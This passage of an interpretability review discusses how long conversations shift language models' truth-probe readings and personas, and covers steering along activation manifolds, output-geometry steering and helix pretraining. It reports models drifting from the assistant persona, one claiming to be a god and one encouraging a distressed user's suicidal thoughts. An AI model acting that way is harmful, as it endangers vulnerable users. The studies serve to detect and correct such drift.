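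They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced, as if it had. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. With the retrained probe, the margin for general facts stayed roughly level, while the margin for questions on each conversation's topic became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

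| Questions answered correctly | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakras result is easier to interpret, because the correct answer to a question such as "Do you experience qualia?" is open to dispute.

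The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as the probe could reliably detect truth, and continued through the later layers. The reversal also occurred when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. It was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so the researchers could not use it for the main test.

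In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings shifted back and forth with the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues also added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user revealed that the conversation had been an evaluation and the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions then recovered substantially but stayed below zero.

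Stories had much less effect than conversations. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed Gemma's readings. A story about a language model that becomes conscious changed them somewhat more, but far less than the conversation on the same subject. The stories also differed from the conversations in other ways, including the number of turns and who made the claims. Telling the same events once as a story and once as a dialogue would isolate the effect of the fictional frame.

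Earlier conversation can also change the effect of steering. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction, at the token just before the answer, that pushed Gemma towards "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakras conversation, the same push moved its answers to chakra questions towards "no". After the consciousness conversation, it still pushed answers towards "yes". The truth probe was taken from a different token position, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the information that probe detects.

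### Belief, role or faulty probe

These reversals have at least three possible explanations. The model's estimate of what is true may have changed, the model may be playing a character who holds different views, or the probe may be measuring something other than truth.

The changed answers fit a change of belief, but the swings in the argument are hard to reconcile with a correct belief. The best forecast of a correct belief is its present value, yet anyone who knows whose turn is next can forecast these swings. Lampinen and colleagues favour the role explanation partly for this reason, and the weak effect of stories also supports it. The similar results from replayed and live conversations are weaker evidence, since the model receives the same kind of text in both.

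Even after retraining, the probe may not track truth. On opposite day, a speaker says false things without believing them, so a probe trained to ignore that game could have learned to track what the speaker sincerely believes. That would match the truth on general facts, where the chakra character is usually right, but not on chakras. The stable readings on general facts show only that the probe still works where the character's beliefs match the truth. There may also be no single truth direction to find. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a proposal by Ying and colleagues that models represent truth along many directions, some general and some specific to a subject.

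Training a new probe on chakra questions after the conversation wouldn't show whether the model kept a separate record of the truth. If the model gets every answer wrong, a direction that marks its preferred answers also marks the true ones once we reverse its sign, so the probe would succeed either way. A better test would include claims about chakras that the character gets right, and false beliefs that the character would hold about subjects the conversation never mentioned. A direction that tracks truth would then give different results from one that tracks the character's beliefs.

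Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical characters, including Darwin in 1882, and the model adopted the character in every identity check. For each character, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed, such as that an ether carries light, and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. The truth probe scored the believed falsehoods only slightly higher than the rejected ones and did not score them as true.

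The researchers got similar results by fine-tuning the model on answers written in character. On a probe scale where 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, falsehoods the character believes rose by only 0.05. When the researchers had the model assert one of these falsehoods and then asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", it defended the claim 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the character would also have accepted. It often withdrew the claim while staying in character. More intensive character training raised the probe score by 0.12 and the defence rate to 62%.

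These results suggest that a model can play a role without much change in a truth probe's output, which seems to conflict with the chakras reversal. One likely reason is that Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts described a character, while in the chakras conversation the model asserted the disputed claims turn after turn. The two studies also used different models and probes. Testing both kinds of prompt on one model with one probe would show which difference matters.

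Sturgeon and colleagues also give a clear example of a probe's direction going out of date, though training caused the change rather than conversation. After the intensive character training, a newly trained truth probe had an average cosine similarity of only 0.40 with the original, an angle of about 66°. The new probe gave lower truth scores to modern facts that the character would have rejected, while the old probe did not. The new probe's result was consistent with the model's behaviour, since the trained model denied such facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

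### Changes in statements and actions

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared what models said and did before and after long tasks, without examining activations. The tasks included debating another model, facing ten rounds of persuasion, and reading up to 80,000 words of political writing. To measure behaviour, they had the models choose among tools or actions that each implied a position.

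| Model and task | Stated positions that changed | Actions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5, reading | 13.5% | 10.1% |

Reading generally moved stated positions towards the politics of the text. Some answers would change if the questions were asked again, but random variation wouldn't explain this pattern. During persuasion, statements changed in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A researcher who checked only statements or only actions would misjudge both the size and the timing of the shift.

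The shift doesn't seem to come from a few persuasive sentences. Geng and colleagues masked up to 200 of the sentences most similar in meaning to each survey topic. After Grok 4 read conservative texts, its shift rate was 90% both with nothing masked and with 200 sentences masked. They attribute the change to the overall framing of the text, which is consistent with either a new belief or a new role. A model that stays in a role can act on it, so changed actions alone don't show which of the two the model has adopted.

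### Drift away from the assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer questions in the roles of 275 characters, such as a consultant and a ghost. They averaged the activations over each character's answers. Between 4 and 19 principal components explained 70% of the variance among these averages. The main component ran from fantastical characters to ones that resemble a helpful assistant. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the model's normal answers minus the average for the characters.

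They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each subject. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature.

The user's latest message affects the model's position on the axis more than the gradual build-up that "drift" suggests. A representation of that message explained 53–77% of the variance in the model's next position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since the last reply. The user's messages also depend on the conversation so far, so a conversation can keep a model away from the assistant end if it keeps leading the user to write messages that have this effect. Asking a routine coding question after a long emotional conversation would show how much of the displacement persists without such messages.

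Position on the axis is related to behaviour. In Qwen, the further a first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model gave a harmful answer to the next question, with correlations of 0.39–0.52. Lu and colleagues also tested a correction called activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the rule adds 2v to an activation at 3 and does not change an activation above 5. Capping activations at several layers cut harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

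Lu and colleagues calculated the axis from separate answers, so its meaning could in principle change during a long conversation. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping activations along the axis reduced this harm, so the axis evidently still affected the model's behaviour late in the conversation. This makes movement along the axis a better explanation for the drift than probe failure.

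### A procedure for long conversations

1. Ask questions in copies of the conversation. After each turn, copy the conversation so far, add a test question to the copy, and continue the original without it. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) does this with numbered options, so that the probabilities of single digits give the model's current choice. The question can still affect the reading in the copy, but it can't affect later turns.

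2. Keep a set of questions that the conversation shouldn't affect. If the old probe fails on these, its readings on the topic mean little. If it still works, it may yet fail on the topic, so include topical questions on which truth and role disagree. Check its sensitivity as well as its accuracy. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for four states, such as interest and impulsivity, in eight models. They still separated high from low after the first turn, but the average gap for interest shrank from 3.2 to 2.4 standard deviations.

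3. Refit the probe at each turn and compare the directions. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) did this for a probe of agreement in discussions and found that neighbouring turns had the most similar directions. Small samples also make directions differ. If each fitted direction is the true one plus independent, perpendicular noise of equal length, two fits have a cosine of only 0.5 even though nothing has changed. Fitting two probes on separate halves of the data from one turn gives the right baseline.

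4. Compare the manifolds before and after. Use the same reference inputs at both points and calculate all the distances between their activations. If the distances match, find the shift and rotation that best align the two sets, then test the alignment on inputs left out of the fit. If they don't match, look beyond the first two components, since an old arrangement can survive alongside a new one.

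5. Check behaviour. Ask the model to defend its answer, give it a problem whose solution depends on that answer, and let it choose an action. Then end the role explicitly and repeat the questions. An immediate return to the original answers would favour a role, while answers that persist and guide unrelated reasoning would favour a change of belief.

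## Testing whether the model uses the shape

Researchers intervene on the activations to test whether the model uses a fitted map to produce its answers, because a map can stay accurate through a whole conversation even if the model doesn't use it.

### Swapping activations between prompts

The simplest change is to replace an activation with one from another run. Suppose a model processes "What day is two days after Monday?" and, in a separate run, "What day is three days after Tuesday?" We copy the activation at the last token of the Tuesday question into the same layer of the Monday run. If the model now answers "Friday" instead of "Wednesday", the copied activation contained the information the later layers used to produce the answer.

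Swapping a whole activation doesn't test a shape, because it copies everything else too. A narrower swap copies only the part in a chosen subspace:

h_new = h + RRᵀ(h′ − h)

Here h is the original activation, h′ is the activation from the other run, and the columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors. For the ideal weekday ring, R would have two columns, u and v.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used such swaps in *Arithmetic in the Wild* to work out how Llama 3.1 8B answers these questions. They trained R to find a subspace, of at most eight dimensions for weekdays and months, in which a swap changed the answer as predicted. Swaps of the starting day or month at the last token, just before the MLP block of layer 18, had this effect over 95% of the time. Just after the block, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the block had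 already combined the month with the number to be added. However, probes could not reliably find a ring for the answer at that token until layers 22–25.

Llama adds ordinary numbers at layer 18, as described earlier, even though there is a ring of months at the word "August". The evidence comes from copying sums between prompts. When Feucht and colleagues copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama answered "February", the 14th month counting from January, about as often as it answers such questions correctly without a swap. When they copied the sum from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, it tended to answer 14. Over all such swaps, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month.

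### When a push has little effect

A push along a direction can also fail because of the context. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of a small push v on the total probability of a concept's words into three factors:

change ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(Jv, r)

J converts the push into changes in the scores of all possible next words, and r is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. If the push raises every score equally, σ(Jv) is zero and the probabilities stay the same. The correlation is positive if the scores of the concept's words increase more than those of other words.

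The middle factor, σ(r), equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the concept's current total probability. It is 0.5 when q is 0.5 but about 0.1 when q is 0.01. A push towards Tuesday will therefore do little in a sentence where a weekday is unlikely to come next. If an intervention fails in one context, the model may still use the same direction in another.

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A low σ(Jv) cut the effect of steering by 84%, and a low σ(r) cut it by 95%. The output was sensitive mainly to the equivalent of 23–47 directions, depending on the model, and these directions varied with the context. Training linear probes only within the sensitive directions improved median steering performance by 17–118% and lowered accuracy at detecting the concepts by 3%. An ordinary probe can therefore detect a concept slightly better while being much worse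 at finding what the model uses.

### A straight line from Monday to Thursday

To test whether a model uses a curve, researchers compare steering along it with steering in a straight line. On the ideal weekday ring, Monday is at 0° and Thursday at about 154.3°. A path around the ring from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. The midpoint of the straight line is 0.81 radii from those two days, the nearest ones, and only cos(77.1°) ≈ 0.22 radii from the centre. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, activations for evenly uncertain prompts kept 73–79% of their usual radius, so they were much farther from the centre than this midpoint.

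A toy calculation shows what this can do to the output. Say each day's score is 10 times the activation's component along that day's direction, in units of the radius, and that all other words together have a fixed score of 5. Exponentiating the scores and rescaling them gives the probabilities:

| Position | Most probable days | All other words |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's place on the ring | Monday 95% | 0.6% |
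| Midpoint of the straight line | Tuesday and Wednesday, 4% each | 89% |
| Same angle, on the ring | Tuesday and Wednesday, about 49.5% each | 0.9% |

The straight path fails here because moving towards the centre lowers the scores of the most likely days, even though nothing in the calculation measures distance along the ring. So if straight steering fails in a real model, that is only weak evidence that the model uses the curve.

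### Steering Llama around the week

Wurgaft and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, distances along the activation manifold they fitted at layer 28 closely matched distances along the behaviour manifold. This comparison involved no intervention, so it can't show that one manifold affects the other.

For the causal test, the researchers took pairs of values such as Monday and Thursday and placed 50 points along each route between their centroids. They inserted each point at the last token of 16 prompts and recorded the output. Probability moved through the days in order on the curved route, but tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours on the straight one. In the interactive example in Goodfire's article about the study, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, words that aren't weekdays also gain probability partway along the straight route, much as in the toy calculation.

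To measure how unnatural an output p is, Wurgaft and colleagues found the nearest point q on the behaviour manifold and calculated

D = −ln Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

D is zero if the two distributions match, and 0.35 if one puts all the probability on Monday and the other splits it evenly between Monday and Thursday. The total of D over the 50 points of each route was on average 2.8 times lower for the curved route.

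They also ran the test in reverse, choosing 20 output distributions along the behaviour manifold and searching for a path of activations that would produce them. The search started from a straight line and could bend it. They then measured how closely the resulting path followed the activation manifold, where an R² of 1 would mean that the path lay exactly on it.

| Task | Unnaturalness, curved route | Unnaturalness, straight route | Reverse search, R² | Straight line, R² |
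|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The search moved the path well towards the curve in every task but recovered it only in part.

### The late layer and the baseline

These experiments are good evidence that the region around the curve matters for Llama's output, but weaker evidence about how Llama works out the answer, because only four layers remain after layer 28. Similar activations will usually give similar probabilities this close to the output, which makes the match between the two curves less striking than Goodfire suggests, even though activations and outputs need not have the same geometry. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama had already done the addition by layer 18, so steering at layer 28 probably changes the answer after the model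 has calculated it.

The two routes differed in more than shape. On the curved route, Wurgaft and colleagues changed only the activation's first 64 principal components and kept the rest from the prompt. On the straight route, they replaced the whole activation with a blend of two averages, which removed other information about the prompt. That loss may have caused some of the damage. Changing only the 64 components on both routes would separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the shape.

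The curve has another advantage over the straight line from Monday to Thursday, because the researchers fitted it through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday, which the line doesn't use. A useful third route would join neighbouring centroids with straight segments. On the ideal ring, this route stays at least 0.90 radii from the centre. If it worked as well as the spline, the benefit would come from passing through known states in order, and the exact curve between them would matter little.

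The unnaturalness score depends on the fitted curve too. It counts an even split between Monday and Thursday as unnatural, although a model with good evidence for both days should give exactly that output. For weekdays, the average D over 50 points is about 0.019 on the straight route and 0.007 on the curved one, which is a more striking ratio than difference. The outputs were close to the behaviour curve for most of both routes, so the difference may come from short stretches or from a few pairs of days.

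The reverse search could change only the first 32 principal components, so it couldn't find paths that produce the same outputs through other directions. For months, letters and ages, the researchers also added a small penalty on changes in the activation's length. On a ring centred on the origin, this penalty favours the arc over the straight line. They used no penalty for weekdays, and the R² was still 0.77, so the penalty can't explain that result.

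In all four tasks, the answers have an order that is already known and appear as the next word. Wurgaft and colleagues say that abstract behaviours such as refusal or persuasion, and outputs longer than one token, remain to be tested. It may be hard to fit a behaviour manifold for those.

### Grids, cylinders and a video model

Wurgaft and colleagues also steered in two dimensions, using prompts whose words follow a random walk, as in the last section. The walks were on a five-by-five grid and a nine-by-nine cylinder, and each prompt had 2,048 words. They fitted the smoothest surface through the words' centroids. Distances along this surface correlated with distances between outputs at 0.99 for both shapes, compared with 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder when they used straight-line distances.

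Steering along one coordinate of the grid's surface moved the predictions up or down while they stayed in much the same column, and steering along the other moved them sideways. Steering in a straight line again made the predictions jump. The two coordinates can therefore be controlled separately, but the researchers supplied each word's true position when they fitted the surface, so the experiment doesn't show how to discover such coordinates for an unfamiliar concept.

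A further experiment, in Llama 3.1 70B, found a shape that comes closer to representing belief. The researchers grouped weekday questions by the number of days to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20, because larger numbers leave the model less certain. Each group formed its own ring, and the rings together made a curved cylinder. Steering around each of the first three rings kept the days in order, and the predictions were more spread out on each successive ring. So one coordinate tracks the day and the other tracks uncertainty about it. This captures more than a single ring can, but two coordinates still can't represent every possible belief about seven days.

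The study's last test of the reverse search used a small network that predicts video frames of a car on a hill. When the target outputs lay along the behaviour manifold, the search found activations close to the activation manifold. When the targets instead followed the shortest route between two output distributions, the activations left the manifold to match them. Recovering the activation manifold therefore depends on choosing targets along the behaviour manifold.

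### Distance measured by output probabilities

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, start from the outputs instead of fitting a shape to the activations. They argue that two activations should count as close if they give similar probabilities. They study the model's final step, which turns an activation h into probabilities:

P(y | h) = exp(h·g_y) / Σ exp(h·g_z)

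Each word y has an output vector g_y, and the sum runs over all words z. At the midpoint of a straight line between two activations, each word's probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its probabilities at the two ends, which favours words that are reasonably likely at both.

Suppose one activation gives Monday a probability of 0.79, Thursday 0.01 and "the" 0.20, and another swaps the two days' probabilities. The geometric means are 0.089, 0.089 and 0.20, which become 0.24, 0.24 and 0.53 when rescaled to sum to 1. "The" is now the most probable word, although both activations gave it only 0.20. An ordinary average would give 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20.

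To follow the ordinary average, Park, Nief and colleagues describe each activation by its average output vector:

φ(h) = Σ P(y | h) g_y

They then move in a straight line in φ, which blends the two sets of probabilities. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, this route gives those two days equal probability, while the route around the ring leads to Tuesday and Wednesday. Which route is better depends on what the halfway point should represent. A story that moves from Monday to Thursday should pass through the days between, but a reader who can't tell whether it is Monday or Thursday has no reason to think it is Tuesday. The blend may therefore be the more natural path for a change of belief, even though it scores badly against a fitted ring.

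They also developed a method called dual steering, which starts from a linear probe β. Among all activations that give the probe the desired reading, it chooses the one whose output probabilities differ least from the original ones, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They proved that the solution has the form

φ(h′) = φ(h) + tβ

for some number t. If changing a concept can leave all the other choices in the output alone, dual steering also disturbs those choices as little as possible. After "He is my", steering from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" without affecting "friend".

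In practice, the method takes many small steps, each of which solves

(C + αI)Δh = εβ

Here C is the covariance of the output vectors under the current probabilities, and ε sets the size of the step. When a few words have nearly all the probability, C has almost no variance in most directions, so the method adds a small multiple of the identity matrix I to keep the equation solvable.

Park, Nief and colleagues tested this on verb forms and on English and French words in Gemma 3 4B, and on pictures in MetaCLIP 2, a model that matches images with text. Dual and straight steering both brought the target concept's probability close to 1, but dual steering generally changed the other probabilities less. For one prompt ending with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", straight steering from "maintain" towards "maintains" gave much of the probability to "to" along the way, while dual steering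 moved the probability directly between the verb forms.

Straight steering also worked well when nearly all the probability stayed on pairs such as "father" and "mother", which often happened when the steering direction was a difference between average activations. The language tests used contexts where such words already had at least 70% of the probability. Every test was at the model's final step, and Park, Nief and colleagues leave earlier layers to future work.

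One can extend the idea to earlier layers by measuring how each small change in an activation affects the output. Shafran and Geva's factor σ(Jv) is one such measure, and Wurgaft and colleagues' reverse search applies the same idea to longer paths. In both accounts, straight-line distance between activations can be misleading, but they differ on whether the activations that usually occur should also constrain the path.

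### Learning which activations are typical

Fitting a curve requires a known concept with ordered values. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* by learning the overall distribution of activations. They trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on a billion activations from a middle layer of a Llama model as it processed web text. They made separate versions for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

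The diffusion model can then repair an activation after steering. The researchers rescale the activation, mix it equally with random noise, and have the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. Ideally, the result keeps the intended change but otherwise resembles an activation from ordinary text. More noise allows a larger repair but removes more of the original content.

They applied this process to real activations from the larger Llama. Putting the results back into Llama raised its prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder. The diffusion model can also generate activations from pure noise. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, these generated activations scored 5.93 against real ones, compared with 2.60 between two samples of real activations. The learned distribution is therefore a good approximation of the real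 one, though measurably different.

Repairing activations made steering more effective at the same level of fluency, both for 500 randomly chosen sparse-autoencoder directions and for three character traits. A language model graded the text. In sentiment tests on the smaller Llama, the repair helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation, which is when steering is most likely to produce abnormal activations.

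These results support the idea that unusual activations damage the output, and they don't depend on the assumption that normal activations lie on a low-dimensional surface. But the diffusion model repairs each activation without information about the rest of the text, so it could replace an abnormal activation with one that is normal in general but wrong for that text. Repairing the midpoint between the Monday and Thursday activations would be an informative test. The result might resemble Tuesday and Wednesday, or it might resemble uncertainty between Monday and Thursday, and it wouldn't depend on a ring fitted beforehand.

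### Training towards a helix

If a shape is useful for a calculation, giving it to a model during training should help the model learn. Hong, Ma and Zhao tested this in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* by training small language models on web text with a few addition problems. For part of the training, they added a penalty that pulled the activations for the numbers 0 to 999 towards a helix. The ideal coordinates of a number x were

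cos(2πx/T) and sin(2πx/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000, together with x/1,000

The penalty compared the similarities between all pairs of numbers in the activations with those on the helix. It was zero when the two arrangements differed by no more than a shift, a rotation or a change in overall size.

In a 53-million-parameter model whose training text was 2% arithmetic, the helix raised accuracy on new addition problems from 18.4% to 69.9%, averaged over the course of training. Across eight pairs of runs, the worst run with the helix beat the best run without it. Models with 190 and 505 million parameters gained about as much. A shuffled helix, which gave each number another number's position, didn't help, so the gain depended on placing each number correctly.

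More training reduced the helix's advantage. With four times as much text, the smallest model's average accuracy was 85.1% with the helix and 68.7% without it. The helix therefore mainly helps a model learn to add sooner, and a model can also learn without it.

Part of the benefit arises because the tokenizer makes each number up to 999 a single token, so nothing in the input shows that 47 is four tens and seven units. When the researchers supplied separate digits, the model learned about as fast as it did with the best helix training, and adding the helix helped little. Using one circle for each digit also worked almost as well as the full helix, so exposing the tens and units seems to matter more than the exact shape.

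The shape also has to suit the calculation. Adding a fixed number turns each circle by a fixed angle, but multiplying doesn't. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned early versions of OLMo-2-7B on several operations at once, the helix raised accuracy by 12–21 points for addition and subtraction and lowered it by 11–12 points for multiplication.

A higher score alone doesn't prove a model uses the shape it was trained towards. In Todd and colleagues' work on months, described earlier, most of the improvement came from changes outside the target circles. Hong and colleagues have more direct evidence in one case. They kept some three-digit numbers out of every arithmetic problem and placed those numbers on the helix. The model then added numbers from 700 to 999 correctly 99% of the time, compared with at most about 11% without the helix. The researchers also gave a held-out number another number's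 coordinates. In seven of eight runs, the model then treated the held-out number as the other number in 94–99% of the problems.

The evidence is less complete for existing models. In OLMo-2 models of three sizes, replacing a number's helix coordinates with those of a wrong number made accuracy collapse wherever the model could add, so those models depend on that part of the activation. But moving their activations onto the ideal helix, without further training, never improved the answers. Training towards the helix was also slightly harmful once a model could already solve more than about 80% of the problems. A trained model can evidently rely on its own irregular arrangement, which a cleaner shape may disturb. The benefits may also be limited to a few concepts. In a fine-tuning test of 36 concepts, only numbers and months clearly gained from target shapes that didn't already contain the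 answers.
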